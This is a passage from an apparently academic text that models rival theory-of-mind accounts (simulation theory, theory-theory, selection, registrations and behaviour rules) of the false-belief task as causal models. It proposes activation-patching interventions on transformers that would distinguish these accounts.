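If both of them want the marble, the predictor goes to the box and expects Anna to go to the basket. No arrow runs from B or G to C, which is what "off-line" means in a causal model. Setting B to "drawer" should change where the predictor expects Anna to go, but not where the predictor goes.

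In *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) looked for such an arrow in people. Participants watched a ball being buried in a sandbox and then moved to a new spot. A second person saw the burial but, in some trials, missed the move. The participants then searched for the ball themselves. In two studies, their searches leaned towards the first spot when the other person falsely believed the ball was still there. In a third, larger study, the participants did not know where the ball had gone. Samuel and colleagues expected this to strengthen the bias, but they found none. They think the results overall fit better with people representing the belief as someone else's. Even a reliable bias would not have proved simulation, because expecting the other person to reach for the first spot might interfere with one's own reaching.

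A predictor can also use d to explain an action, by trying out pretend beliefs and desires until d returns what the person did. Spaulding's *Simulation Theory* calls this retrodictive simulation, and it is the simulationist version of inverse planning. Gordon's *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025) points out that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum accepted in 2009 that observers might invert their own planning process instead of a theory of planning, and that this would fit the data just as well. The close match between inverse-planning models and people's judgements about the food trucks therefore doesn't favour theory-theory.

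### When the predictor's own knowledge leaks in

We add a variable, Leak, to represent the egocentric errors that simulation theorists expect. Leak is 1 when the move that Anna missed stays on her list.

O_Anna = (S) if P = 0 and Leak = 0, and (S, E) otherwise

When Leak = 1, Anna's list is (basket, box), so B = box, the answer many three-year-olds give. If a leak happens with probability ℓ, the predictor gives the false-belief answer with probability 1 − ℓ.

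In a sandbox, a leak can also be partial. Other researchers have used the task to measure egocentric bias, by asking participants where someone else will search. If the ball moves from S to E, measured in centimetres along the box, the simplest rule is

estimate = (1 − ℓ)S + ℓE

With S = 20, E = 100 and ℓ = 0.1, the estimate is 28 cm, which is 8 cm too close to the real location.

Other accounts also predict egocentric errors. In Asakura and Inui's model, a child sometimes copies their own belief, and Leslie's mindreader starts from a belief that matches reality. These errors replace the finished answer, whereas a leak enters before the reasoning starts. A different story can tell the two kinds of error apart. The marble starts in a basket in the kitchen. While Anna is away, Ben moves it to a box in the kitchen and then carries the empty basket into the garden. Asked whether Anna thinks the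 marble is in the kitchen or the garden, a predictor who copies their own view still gives the right answer, the kitchen. But if only the basket's new position leaks in, the predictor combines that position with Anna's belief that the marble is in the basket, and says the garden.

A simulation has to block some of the predictor's own beliefs and use others. For example, someone who imagines believing that Rome is in France can conclude, within the pretence, that people in Rome speak French, by using their real belief that people in France speak French.

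### Simulative reasoning in AI

AI researchers have discussed programs that reason in this way since the 1970s, mainly because it saves work. Barnden's *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* sets out the steps for a system that holds three facts about a man called Xavier. Here bel(Xavier, p) means that Xavier believes p.

bel(Xavier, Mike is tall)

bel(Xavier, if Mike is tall, then Sue is short)

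bel(Xavier, if Sue is short, then Sue is clever)

The system opens a temporary workspace, strips "bel(Xavier, …)" from each line and treats what remains as fact. It then applies modus ponens twice, each time inferring "q" from "p" and "if p, then q", and reaches "Sue is clever". It closes the workspace and puts this conclusion back inside "bel(Xavier, …)", giving "bel(Xavier, Sue is clever)".

Without simulation, the system needs rules about belief. One option is a "lifted" modus ponens, which leads from bel(Xavier, p) and bel(Xavier, if p, then q) to bel(Xavier, q). This rule is an f′ that parallels f. Another option is to store the same principle as a general statement about believers and reason from it, which takes at least two steps for each step of Xavier's. If Xavier's reasoning has ten steps, the system needs at least 20. If the question is what Yolanda thinks Xavier thinks, it needs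 at least 40. A simulator still takes ten steps and only has to remove and restore one more layer of belief.

Stich and Nichols objected that simulation is less simple than it looks, because something has to feed in the pretend beliefs and handle the output. Barnden calls this machinery the "simulation cocoon" and agrees that it isn't trivial, but reports that AI researchers had built it without great difficulty. The system only has to keep track of whose conclusions they are, and doesn't need to represent that it is simulating anyone.

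Barnden points out another advantage of simulation: when a simulator learns a new way of reasoning or corrects an old one, it automatically attributes the change to everyone else. A system with lifted rules has to change those rules separately, and this difference suggests a test.

### Goldman, Gordon, Heal and Perner

Barnden's system starts from beliefs that it already attributes to Xavier, but nobody in Anna's story says what she believes. Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, distinguishes two kinds of simulation that differ on this point. In content simulation, the predictor's thoughts have the same contents as the other person's, and rules such as those of logic or grammar lead from one content to the next. Sven's case is an example, because the inference would work equally well if Sven only wished that all Italians liked pasta and that Maria were Italian.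 In attitude simulation, the predictor also goes through the same attitudes, such as seeing, believing or fearing.

Perner thinks that the false-belief question requires attitude simulation, because Anna's belief does not follow logically from the events of the story. The predictor would have to simulate her not seeing the move, and from that her outdated belief. In our equations, this step produces O_Anna. He doubts that simulation alone is enough. The imagined scene is the same whether the predictor is simulating Anna's knowledge, her belief or a mere pretence, so the predictor has to stipulate at the start that the imagined events count as perceived, and he regards that stipulation as theory.

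Perner also reports evidence that children don't simulate in such tasks. In his story, John puts chocolates on the top shelf, and someone moves them to the bottom shelf while he is out. Of 30 children aged about five, 70% knew what John would say if asked where the chocolates are. Only 33% knew that he would say "yes" if asked whether he knows where they are. A child who imagines being John should find both questions easy. Robert Gordon objected that children may expect John to doubt himself, but Perner replied that older children, not younger ones, should then make the mistake more often. The sample was small, and the result doesn't show how adults would answer.

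In Alvin Goldman's version of simulation theory, the predictor runs the simulation, introspects on the resulting state to recognise it as a belief, and then judges that Anna has this belief. A causal model of this version therefore needs a variable for the kind of state, with values such as belief and desire, and an arrow from the simulated state to that variable.

Gordon's account does not use introspection. To find out whether Anna believes something, the predictor imagines being Anna and asks whether it is true. Because this is a question about reality asked from her perspective, the model needs a frame but no variable for the kind of mental state. Peter Carruthers objects that this may work for beliefs, but it is hard to see how it could work for intentions or fears.

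In his 2025 paper, Gordon adds that predictors do not start with a separate picture of the other person's world. By default, both share the same facts, and the predictor only records differences, much as digital video stores what has changed since the previous frame. If Δ is the list of events that Anna missed, then

O_Anna = O_self without the events in Δ

and Δ is empty until something calls for a correction. What looked like a leak is then a missing correction. On this version, it is natural to expect B and R to be the same variable when Anna has seen everything. Patching a different place into her belief would then also change the answer to where the marble really is. In the marble model above, B and R are separate even when they have the same value, so the patch would change only the answer about Anna. Researchers can test this difference with ordinary interchange interventions on stories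 in which Anna's belief is true.

Jane Heal limits simulation to rational steps between thoughts. If we know that someone wants sushi and believes they can order it by phone, we can simulate their decision to call. But we need information about a drug's effects to predict what someone will do when we know only that they have taken it. A causal model of Heal's version therefore needs a second mechanism, which uses a theory, for cases like the drug.

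| Version | What it adds to O_Anna, f and B | Must both uses share machinery? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman | the kind of state, found by introspection | apparently yes, in his later work |
| Gordon | a list of corrections, empty by default | yes |
| Heal | a theory of non-rational effects | no |
| Perner, content simulation | the other person's premises as inputs | left open |
| Perner, attitude simulation | the attitude, which the predictor has to stipulate | left open |

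### Why swapping values cannot show that a mechanism is shared

Heal answers "no" because of a thought experiment in which people have two decision systems that follow exactly the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. Heal thinks that running the second system would still be simulation, so a definition should not mention machinery. But Susan Hurley defines simulation as the reuse of a mechanism, so running the second system would not count. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft add that having two systems would be wasteful and would make it hard to explain how imagined and real beliefs combine, as in the case of Rome.

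Simulation theorists and theory theorists both need more evidence than matching answers because, as Spaulding notes, someone who applies a theory may also happen to reason as the other person does.

To see why interchange interventions have trouble here, we can turn the mechanism itself into a variable, K, whose value is a function.

R = K(O_self)

B = K(O_Anna)

In the simulation model, a single variable K has arrows into both R and B, whereas in the theory-theory model R and B have separate parents, K_R and K_B. Training has fixed the network's weights, so K has the value f in every run, and an interchange intervention on K only replaces f with f. Swapping K_R or K_B changes nothing for the same reason. If f and f′ always agree, swapping the other variables can't distinguish the two models either.

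Researchers can instead look inside f and swap its intermediate values. Suppose f first finds M, the number of the latest entry on the list, and then reads off the place at that entry. In the original story, Anna watches the marble go from the basket to the drawer, and the question is where she thinks it is. Her list is (basket, drawer), so M = 2 and the answer is "drawer". In the counterfactual story, the marble goes into the box and stays there, and the question is where it really is, so M = 1. We patch this M into the original run.

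If both questions use the same steps, the network should now read the first entry on Anna's list and answer "basket". The answer "box" would mean the patch carried over the finished answer. If the answer stays at "drawer", the researcher should try the same swap between two belief questions. If the swap works there but fails between a reality question and a belief question, that would count against shared steps.

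Successful patching between the two kinds of question would still not rule out Heal's two systems, because two copies of f could represent M in the same way. To rule them out, researchers have to alter f and see whether both judgements change in the same way. Suppose Anna puts the marble in the basket, watches Ben move it to the drawer, and leaves before he moves it to the box. Researchers then alter f so that it returns the second-to-last place.

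| | Where is the marble? | Where does Anna think it is? |
|---|---|---|
| f unaltered | box | drawer |
| One shared f, altered | drawer | basket |
| Separate f and f′, only f altered | drawer | drawer |

The usual false-belief story won't do for this alteration, because Anna's list has only one entry. Her list needs at least two places.

Geiger and colleagues extend causal abstraction to cover such alterations. Suppose X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true if X is greater than 5. A hard intervention makes Y true whatever X is. A soft intervention replaces Y's rule, for example with the rule that Y is true if X is at most 5. The most general kind, called an interventional, transforms the existing rule into a new one, for example by negating it. Negating the original rule once has the same effect as the soft intervention. Negating it a second time restores the original rule, whereas repeating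 the soft intervention changes nothing. Changing f to return the second-to-last place is an interventional on every mechanism that contains f.

Interventionals were introduced to describe how researchers change one value in a network when its neurons hold more than one. A network can spread two values over the same two neurons, as if someone had tilted the axes of a graph by 20 degrees, so replacing one neuron's activation disturbs both values. To change only one, a researcher has to rotate the axes back, swap that value and then reverse the rotation. After this procedure, called swapping a subspace, the neurons' new activations depend partly on what their old mechanisms would have computed. Testing whether two judgements share a mechanism goes beyond this original use of interventionals.

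Researchers studying people have to rely on damage that has already happened. After certain brain injuries, patients ignore the left half of what they see and leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with Huntington's disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they can still recognise it from other visual cues. Simulation theorists take such paired deficits as evidence of reuse.

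### What counts as sharing in a transformer

A transformer applies the same weights at every token, whether the question is about Anna, the marble or the weather, so shared weights are not evidence for or against simulation.

Sharing at this level implies little, as the prompting method in *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows. The method first asks a model which events a character knows about, then asks the question with only those events in the prompt. This follows the equations for O_Anna and B, with the whole network as f. On one benchmark's false-belief questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 87.75%, compared with 74.25% when the model was told to reason step by step. But the researchers imposed the two stages through the prompts, so the result does not show that a network goes through them when it reads the whole story and answers at once.

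A claim about attention heads would be more informative. Suppose a network has 1,600 heads, of which 30 matter for the reality question and 30 for the belief question. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about 0.6 heads on average, so an overlap of 20 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the shared heads might only parse the question or copy names. The test therefore also needs a control question unrelated to location or belief, such as what colour the basket is. If 18 of the 20 shared heads also matter for that question, only the other two could be specific to f.

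The same head can compute different things on different inputs, so a claim about subspaces is more exact than a claim about heads. If f is shared, the heads that compute M should write it into the same directions for both questions, and the same later heads should read it from those directions. Swapping only the activations along those directions between a reality question and a belief question would test this.

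Whether a standard transformer can reuse its reasoning also depends on depth, because it shares weights across tokens but not across layers. It can run the same heads on the predictor's evidence at one token and on Anna's at another. But if it works out R in early layers and B in later ones, it has to use different heads for B. Even if those heads follow the same steps, the network has two copies of f, as in Heal's thought experiment. This restriction applies only within a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning starts again at the first layer with each new token, so it can use the same heads to work out R and then B.

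## How to write selection, seeing-based and behaviour-rule accounts as causal models

Several other accounts of mindreading also lead to the answer "basket", but they differ over what the mindreader works out to reach it: a pair of candidate beliefs, something simpler than a belief, or no mental state at all. We can write these accounts with the inputs we already have. S and E are the marble's first and final places, P is 1 if Anna saw the move, and D is 1 if she wants the marble.

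### Leslie's candidates and the true-belief default

Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005), in *Belief-desire reasoning as a process of selection*, divide mindreading into two stages. An automatic mechanism proposes a few plausible contents for Anna's belief, and a "selection processor" then picks one. In the marble story, the candidates are the last place Anna had access to the marble and its current location. The current location starts as the stronger candidate because, without further information, it is the best guess. People's everyday beliefs are usually true, and a marble has one real location but any number of false ones. If Anna missed the move, the processor has to inhibit the current location until the other candidate is stronger.

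Let h be the true candidate's head start, I whether the processor inhibits it, k the strength of the inhibition, and W the lead that remains.

F_I(P) = 1 if P = 0, and 0 if P = 1

F_W(I) = h − kI

F_B(S, E, W) = E if W > 0, and S otherwise

Suppose h = 2 and k = 3. If Anna watched the move, W = 2 and B = box. If she was away, W = −1 and B = basket. A younger child with weaker inhibition, say k = 1, gets W = 1 and answers "box", despite knowing that Anna was away. These numbers are invented, since Leslie and colleagues give none. They describe inhibition as lowering either a candidate's activation or its subjective probability, so their account doesn't specify what inhibition would look like inside a network.

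An older experiment suggests that h depends on how the mindreader knows the truth. Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, had a character announce that he was going to lie about where an object was. Three-year-olds could ascribe the false belief to the person who was lied to if they had only heard where the object really was, but not if they had seen it there.

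### When the character wants to avoid something

Leslie and colleagues compared two versions of the selection process, using a task that four-year-olds find surprisingly hard. Sally wants to put some fish in whichever of two boxes doesn't contain a sick kitten, because the fish would upset the kitten's stomach. While she is fetching the fish, the kitten crawls from the first box into the second. Sally thinks it is still in the first box, so she will put the fish in the second, where the kitten really is.

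The 34 children in the first experiment were four and five years old, and all had passed an ordinary false-belief task. Only 12% of those who heard this story predicted correctly where Sally would go, compared with 94% when Sally saw the kitten move. Nearly all the children could say where Sally thought the kitten was, so they understood her belief and her wish separately but had trouble combining them. The children who failed chose the box without the kitten, so they weren't just pointing to where the kitten really was.

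Let J be 1 if Sally wants to avoid the kitten and 0 if she wants to reach it. In the parallel version, the mindreader has a single pointer, which starts at the kitten's real location. Sally's false belief and her wish to avoid the kitten each push the pointer to the other box, and if both apply, the two pushes have to cancel out.

G = E if I = J, and S if I ≠ J

In the serial version, the mindreader works out Sally's belief first and then places a second pointer relative to it.

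B = S if I = 1, and E if I = 0

G = B if J = 0, and the other box if J = 1

| Does Sally see the kitten move? | What does she want? | I | J | G in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | to reach it | 0 | 0 | second box |
| no | to reach it | 1 | 0 | first box |
| yes | to avoid it | 0 | 1 | first box |
| no | to avoid it | 1 | 1 | second box |

Both versions make the last row hard. In the parallel version, the mindreader has to inhibit an inhibition. In the serial version, the second pointer has to return to a box that the mindreader has just inhibited, and people are also slow to return their visual attention to places they have just inhibited. The versions differ more as causal models than in their answers. In the parallel equation, Sally's false belief appears only as I, and no variable represents where she thinks the kitten is.

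The evidence for the parallel version comes from adding the word "first" to the question. Four of 16 children answered correctly when asked "Where will Sally try to put the fish?", and 10 of 14 did when asked for the first place she would try. Leslie and colleagues think that "first" draws attention to the false candidate and so reduces the other candidate's initial advantage. But the children had already said where Sally thought the kitten was. If they had kept that answer and built on it, as the serial version allows, "first" would have come too late to help. They seem to have worked out the belief again, as the parallel version requires. Leslie and colleagues concede that the serial version could survive if children don't hold on to their first answer.

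They compared pass rates between small groups and checked which version predicted the pattern, but did not fit either version to the data numerically. Their results therefore support an order of difficulty, not particular values of h and k.

Martin Doherty raised a more basic objection. He argued that to pick the right candidate, the processor must already be able to reason about beliefs, which would make the mechanism that proposes candidates redundant. The equations illustrate his point, since P alone determines the choice, as it does in the theory-theory model. Leslie and colleagues leave open what triggers the inhibition, though they presume that recognising what Sally did not see plays a part. Their account does add an intermediate step. Setting I to 0 while P stays at 0 gives "box", and the theory-theory model has no variable that corresponds to I.

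### Apperly and Butterfill's registrations

Talking to someone seems to require quick judgements about what they know, while a jury may spend days on what a defendant believed. In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, Apperly and Butterfill argue that no single system could be both fast enough for conversation and flexible enough for a jury's deliberation. They draw an analogy with number. Infants who see two or three objects go into a box tend to search for that many, but after seeing four go in they tend to search only once. Adults keep this fast, limited system and add counting. Apperly and Butterfill propose that adults likewise have a slow system for beliefs proper and a fast one for something simpler.

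They define the simpler state, registration, in two steps. A person's field is a region of space around them, and they encounter an object at a location when the object is in their field. The definition of a field can take account of barriers or noise but must not refer to anything psychological. A person registers an object at a location if they encountered it there and have not encountered it anywhere else since. The fast system predicts that people will act on an object where they register it.

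Let X_t again be the marble's location after event t, N_t the place where Anna encounters it, and Reg_t the place where she registers it.

N_t = X_t if the marble is in Anna's field, and nothing otherwise

Reg_t = N_t if N_t is a place, and Reg_{t−1} if it is nothing

Anna encounters the marble in the basket, so Reg_1 = basket. She is out of the room when Ben moves it, so N_2 is nothing and Reg_2 stays at "basket". The fast system therefore predicts that she will go to the basket.

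The second equation plays the same role as the theory-theorist's rule for stored beliefs, but its variables can take fewer kinds of value. A registration links a person to an object and a location, or perhaps some other simple property. Nobody can register that there is no red ball in the cupboard. A system that tracks registrations of large melons and of yellow melons probably can't track registrations of large yellow melons. It can represent that someone sees an object, but not whether they see it from the back or from the side. Apperly and Butterfill call such restrictions "signature limits" and suggest looking for the same ones in infants, adults and other animals.

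Registrations must also affect action separately, or combine only in ways that a fixed rule can capture, whereas beliefs combine more freely. In one of Apperly and Butterfill's examples, a woman reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, takes them for sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. To explain this, one has to consider all three factors, and almost anything else one knows might also be relevant.

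The causal model therefore needs a separate B for the slow system, with more parents than Reg, including what people tell Anna and what she infers. Apperly and Butterfill leave open whether an arrow runs from Reg to B. They cite studies in which young children look towards the place where a character will wrongly search, but give the wrong answer when asked. Some of these children are confident enough to bet on their wrong answer. This would make sense if Reg guides their eyes, B guides their answers, and no arrow connects the two. The causal model also needs two outputs, one for where the children look and one for what they answer. A language model has no eye movements to measure, so testing this account on one requires a substitute for the fast response, such as an answer given without written reasoning.

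The evidence for a fast system in adults was preliminary when they wrote. In one experiment, participants saw a computer-generated figure in a scene and judged how many objects they themselves could see. They were slower when the figure could see fewer than they could, even in a block of 52 trials in which they never had to judge what the figure could see.

### Behaviour rules

The best-known evidence for belief-tracking in infants comes from a study of 15-month-olds by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon. An actor watched a slice of watermelon go into a green box but did not see it move to a yellow one. The infants looked longer when the actor reached into the yellow box, as if they had expected her to reach into the green one. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman replied that infants might only be following a rule, such as that people look for objects where they last saw them. Attempts to repeat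 such findings have had mixed results.

We can write this rule without any variable for what Anna thinks.

F_G(S, E, P, D) = E if D = 1 and P = 1, S if D = 1 and P = 0, and nowhere if D = 0

With S = basket, E = box, P = 0 and D = 1, Anna goes to the basket. The rule covers only what she does. To answer a question about what she thinks, a mindreader would need another rule, such as "name the place where she would look if she wanted the marble".

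People and animals might be born with such rules or learn them from regularities in behaviour. According to Apperly and Butterfill, learned associations should be limited to behaviour that the learner has often observed, and should be just as easy to learn when the regularity makes no sense in terms of mental states as when it does. Innate rules need not have either feature. But neither kind of rule represents what is in the other person's mind, so Apperly and Butterfill doubt that rules alone can explain why the figure's view interfered with people's judgements about their own view.

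Animal researchers have found it hard to tell mindreading from behaviour rules. Scrub-jays that hide food while a competitor watches often move it later, and they do so less if they hid it alone. A jay may represent what the competitor saw or follow a rule about which way the competitor was facing. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer* gives a similar rule, that someone will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it, and notes that nonverbal tests usually cannot distinguish such rules from mindreading.

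*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes Andrew Whiten's "intervening variable" as the closest thing to a proposal that could settle the dispute. In the belief model, B is the intervening variable, linking several inputs to several outputs. However, a behaviour-reader could have such a variable too. If a jay kept a record of where a competitor last saw the food and used it for several purposes, its causal model would have the same arrows as the belief model.

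The same person might also use a belief variable at one time and a behaviour rule later. Apperly and Butterfill suggest that a fencer who once had to think about what an opponent expected may, after enough practice, respond directly to how the opponent moves. The causal model after practice would omit B and connect B's parents directly to the action.

### The false-photograph task and domain-general accounts

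A photograph of the marble in the basket goes out of date when Ben moves the marble, much as Anna's belief does. On a domain-general account, the same mechanism handles both. Let C be what a representation shows, and let U be 1 if the representation reflects the move and 0 otherwise.

F_C(S, E, U) = E if U = 1, and S if U = 0

For Anna's belief, U = P. For a photograph, U is 1 if someone took it after the move. If Anna was away and the photograph was taken before the move, C is "basket" in both cases. A theorist who thinks belief has its own machinery would write two mechanisms, one for beliefs and one for pictures, even if they returned the same values. This is the same problem as with f and f′, with photographs in place of the predictor's own reasoning.

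Zaitchik-Samet devised the false-photograph task to find out whether young children's difficulty with false beliefs is specific to minds. Someone photographs an object in one place, the object moves to another, and the experimenter asks where it is in the picture. If three-year-olds fail the false-belief task only because they don't yet understand beliefs, they should find this easy. But preschool children found photographs no easier than beliefs, and changes meant to help them with the photographs did not help. She also ruled out processing limits unrelated to representation as the explanation, and concluded that young children have a wider problem with representations.

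Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, gave three- and four-year-olds closely matched versions of the false-belief and photograph tasks. The tasks were again equally hard on average, but scores on them were not substantially correlated. That is difficult to explain if one mechanism produces both answers, although short tests give noisy scores, which weakens any correlation. Drawing attention to the back of the photograph helped children with the photograph task, but drawing attention to the person with the false belief did not help with the belief task.

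Perner and colleagues think that children confuse the scene in the picture with the scene in front of them. An old photograph correctly shows how things were when someone took it, so it is not false. But Anna's belief is about where the marble is now, and it is wrong. On this reading, the equation for C leaves out a difference that matters to children. Researchers now also use photographs and fictions as controls when they test language models.

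*An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* describes another domain-general theory, which has two mechanisms. One is teleology, the expectation that people will do what is needed in the circumstances. The other is an appreciation of differences in perspective. Teleology explains actions by facts, without attributing beliefs. An example in Apperly and Butterfill's paper is that James ran towards the bus because it was about to depart. Let T be the rule for choosing an action, given a goal and the facts.

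without perspective: G = T(get the marble, E)

with perspective: G = T(get the marble, C)

Anna goes to the box under the first equation and to the basket under the second. T is the same in both, and only the facts given to it differ.

### Hybrid theories

In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) think it is pointless to ask whether theory-theory or simulation theory wins, because too many different processes are called "simulation" and some of them obviously exist. If Stich wants to know what Nichols will believe after adding 123, 456 and 789, he can do the sum himself and predict that Nichols will also believe the answer is 1,368. They call this actual-situation simulation, because the predictor is in much the same situation as the other person. Off-line simulation, which runs on pretend inputs, is a different process and needs its own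 evidence.

Suppose a network uses the same heads to add three numbers and to predict what someone else will think the sum is. Stich and Nichols could accept that without conceding anything about off-line simulation, because the prediction did not require the network to exclude any information it had.

They nevertheless take some kinds of off-line simulation more seriously than others. According to Perner, they are willing to consider it for predicting what people will infer, as in the case of Sven and the pasta, but not for predicting how people will behave. (Perner doubts that this is the right boundary. A chess player can predict an opponent's move by studying the board and asking what the best move is.) In 2003 they published a full hybrid theory. A simple hybrid along these lines would be:

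O_Anna = (S, E) if P = 1, and (S) if P = 0

B = f(O_Anna)

G = F_G(B, D)

The first line is part of a theory about seeing and knowing. The second uses the predictor's own reasoning, and the third is the theory-theorist's law about action. In Anna's story, the model predicts that she will go to the basket.

The division is easier to see in a longer story. Anna and the predictor both know that her mother takes the basket to the market at noon. In the afternoon, applying f to Anna's list gives the conclusion that the marble must be at the market, without a special rule about how people reason about baskets. F_G then gives the prediction that she will go to the market. A network could match the second line of this model but not the third, so evidence that it simulates Anna's inferences would leave open how it predicts her actions. Researchers therefore have to test each mechanism separately.

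### One value under several names

In the story with four events, Anna last sees the marble go into the drawer and misses its return to the basket. Each account has a variable for where the marble is from Anna's point of view, or for something similar.

| Account | Variable | What it can hold | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-theory | Anna's belief | any proposition | drawer |
| Simulation theory | the result of f on Anna's list | any conclusion the predictor can reach | drawer |
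| Selection | the winning candidate | one of a few plausible contents | drawer |
| Two systems (fast) | Anna's registration | a location or other simple property | drawer |
| Behaviour rule | the place where Anna last saw the marble | a place | drawer |
| Domain-general | what Anna's representation shows | anything a picture or belief can show | drawer |

The variables in the table agree because characters in an ordinary false-belief story find out where things are only by seeing them. If T is the last event that Anna saw, every variable has the value X_T, however many times the marble moves.

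An interchange intervention on any of these variables therefore has the same predicted effect on the answer. If a researcher swaps a direction in a network's activations, calls it "Anna's belief" and reports an IIA of 0.9, the score would also be 0.9 if they called it "registration" or "place where Anna last saw the marble". An experiment can distinguish the variables only when their values differ, for example if a friend phones Anna to say that the marble is back in the basket. Her belief changes, but her registration and the place where she last saw the marble are still the drawer.

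## How to find interventions on which the rival models disagree

Researchers who patch a network on ordinary false-belief stories will mostly get results that fit all the rival theories equally well. To choose between two theories, they need a separating intervention, one for which the two causal models predict different outputs. Many pairs of models have one, but not all do, and since the 1980s several philosophers have argued that simulation theory amounts to theory-theory.

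### Four swaps and four answers

In the original story, Anna puts the marble in the basket, Ben moves it to the box while she is away, and the question is where she thinks it is. In the counterfactual story, the marble starts in the drawer and Anna watches Ben move it to the shelf. The question is the same. The theory-theory model gives the variables these values:

| Variable | Original story | Counterfactual story |
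|---|---|---|
| S, first location | basket | drawer |
| E, final location | box | shelf |
| P, whether Anna saw the move | 0 | 1 |
| R, actual location | box | shelf |
| B, Anna's belief | basket | shelf |
| A, answer | basket | shelf |

We now swap one variable at a time into the original run and let the mechanisms do the rest.

| Variable swapped | What follows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| B | A copies the new value of B | shelf |
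| P | P = 1, so B = E | box |
| S | P is still 0, so B = S | drawer |
| R | A ignores R when the question is about belief | basket |

The answers differ because the counterfactual story uses two new places. If the marble had gone from the basket to the box in both stories, swapping B and swapping P would both have given "box", so a researcher could not have distinguished a patch that carried Anna's belief from one that carried only the fact that she was watching.

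We still cannot use the counterfactual story to distinguish Anna's belief from the finished answer or the marble's actual location, since all three are "shelf". We can fix this by having Ben move the marble to a tin after Anna watches it go to the shelf and leaves. The counterfactual question is where the marble really is. Anna's belief is then "shelf", while the actual location and the finished answer are both "tin".

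### Why the theories agree on all four

The simulation model gives the same four answers. In the counterfactual story, Anna's list is (drawer, shelf), so f returns "shelf". Swapping that output into the original run makes the answer "shelf". Swapping P adds the move to her list, making it (basket, box), so f returns "box". Swapping S makes her list (drawer), so f returns "drawer". Swapping R has no effect, because R is not on her list.

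A behaviour rule has no belief to swap, but it can have a variable for where Anna last saw the marble. In the counterfactual story she last saw it on the shelf, so swapping this variable again gives "shelf". The other three swaps give the same results as before.

For the selection model, we have to decide where the true candidate comes from. Leslie's mindreader starts from what they themselves take to be the case, so it is natural to use R:

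F_B(S, R, W) = R if W > 0, and S otherwise

In the counterfactual story, Anna watches the move, so the true candidate, "shelf", keeps its initial advantage and wins. Swapping that story's value of R into the original run changes the true candidate from "box" to "shelf". But Anna was away in the original story, so the processor inhibits "shelf" and the answer stays "basket".

A network that always gave the predicted answer to all four swaps would therefore match all four models. This result would show that the network does not ascribe its own view to everyone, but it would not favor any of the four theories over the others.

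### Interventions that separate them

The table gives each model's predicted answer about Anna. "Theory-theory" here means a version with a separate rule f′ for other people, where the network stores the intermediate steps of f′ differently from those of f. "Simulation" means a version with a single shared f.

| Intervention | Theory-theory | Simulation | Selection | Behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
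| Swap in a belief that Anna got by seeing | shelf | shelf | shelf | shelf |
| Swap in a belief that Anna got by being told | shelf | shelf | shelf | drawer |
| Swap an inference step from a reality question into a belief question | box | basket | box | box |
| Alter the step that works out where the marble is | drawer | basket | drawer | drawer |
| Swap the actual location when Anna saw the move | box | box | shelf | box |
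| Swap in a belief before the question arrives | either | either | either | either |

The models also disagree when Anna is told something false. In the counterfactual story, she sees the marble go into the drawer and leaves, and then a friend phones and says, wrongly, that it is now on the shelf. Theory theory gives "shelf" and needs only a law that people tend to believe what they are told. Simulation theory gives the same answer because the phone call is part of the evidence the predictor imagines having. So does the selection model, if the mechanism that proposes candidates includes what Anna has heard. The behaviour rule and the fast system's registration both give "drawer", where Anna last saw the marble. Defenders of behaviour rules could add that people also look where someone last told them to look, but they would need another addition for every new way of finding something out.

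The rival models predict different answers when we swap an inference step, as in the earlier swap of M, the number of the latest entry on a list. In the original story, Anna watches the marble go from the basket to the box, so M = 2. We replace this value with M = 1 from a reality question. If the network uses the same step for reality and for Anna's beliefs, it now reads the first entry on her list and answers "basket". If it uses a separate step for Anna, it still answers "box".

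*Altering the step.* In the story, Anna sees the marble in the basket and then in the drawer, but misses its move to the box. The researcher again makes f return the second-to-last place. In the model with a shared f, this changes the answer about Anna from "drawer" to "basket". The other three models work out that answer without f, so it stays "drawer". In the selection model, the alteration can affect the true candidate, but the processor inhibits that candidate anyway.

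These two tests correspond to two definitions of simulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first definition requires a simulated state to resemble the state it stands for, and swapping M tests whether the two judgements pass through interchangeable states. The second requires the same mechanism to produce both states, and altering f tests whether the judgements share a mechanism. Each definition alone would count some cases that are not simulation. A super-reasoner could work out a perfect visual image of a banana from a detailed knowledge of vision, without using the visual system, which would satisfy the first definition. Someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge uses the same visual system as a person who sees a banana, but is not simulating that person. A combined definition rules out both cases by requiring resemblance and reuse.

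*Swapping reality when Anna saw the move.* In the original story, Anna now watches the marble go from the basket to the box. We swap in R = shelf. In the selection model, nothing inhibits the true candidate, so Anna's belief changes to "shelf". In the theory-theory model, B has already taken its value from E, so it stays at "box". The same holds for the simulation model, where R and B are separate outputs of f, and for the behaviour rule.

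Gordon's version of simulation theory also predicts "shelf" if B and R are one variable when Anna has seen everything. The selection model has no arrow from B to R, so we can distinguish the two with the test described earlier, in which we swap Anna's belief and ask where the marble really is.

*Swapping the belief before the question* tests when the network forms it. If a network stores Anna's belief as it reads, then at the last word of the story some directions in its activations already encode "basket". Swapping in "shelf" there changes the later answer about her belief but not the answer to "Where did Anna first put the marble?" If the network computes beliefs on demand, it has stored only the events at that point. A researcher can still get the answer "shelf" by changing an event, for example by making the shelf the first location, but that also changes the answer about where Anna first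 put the marble. The swap has to come before the question because afterward both kinds of network have a belief to swap. Each of the four theories can take either form, so this test can only distinguish versions of the same theory.

### Pairs that remain tied

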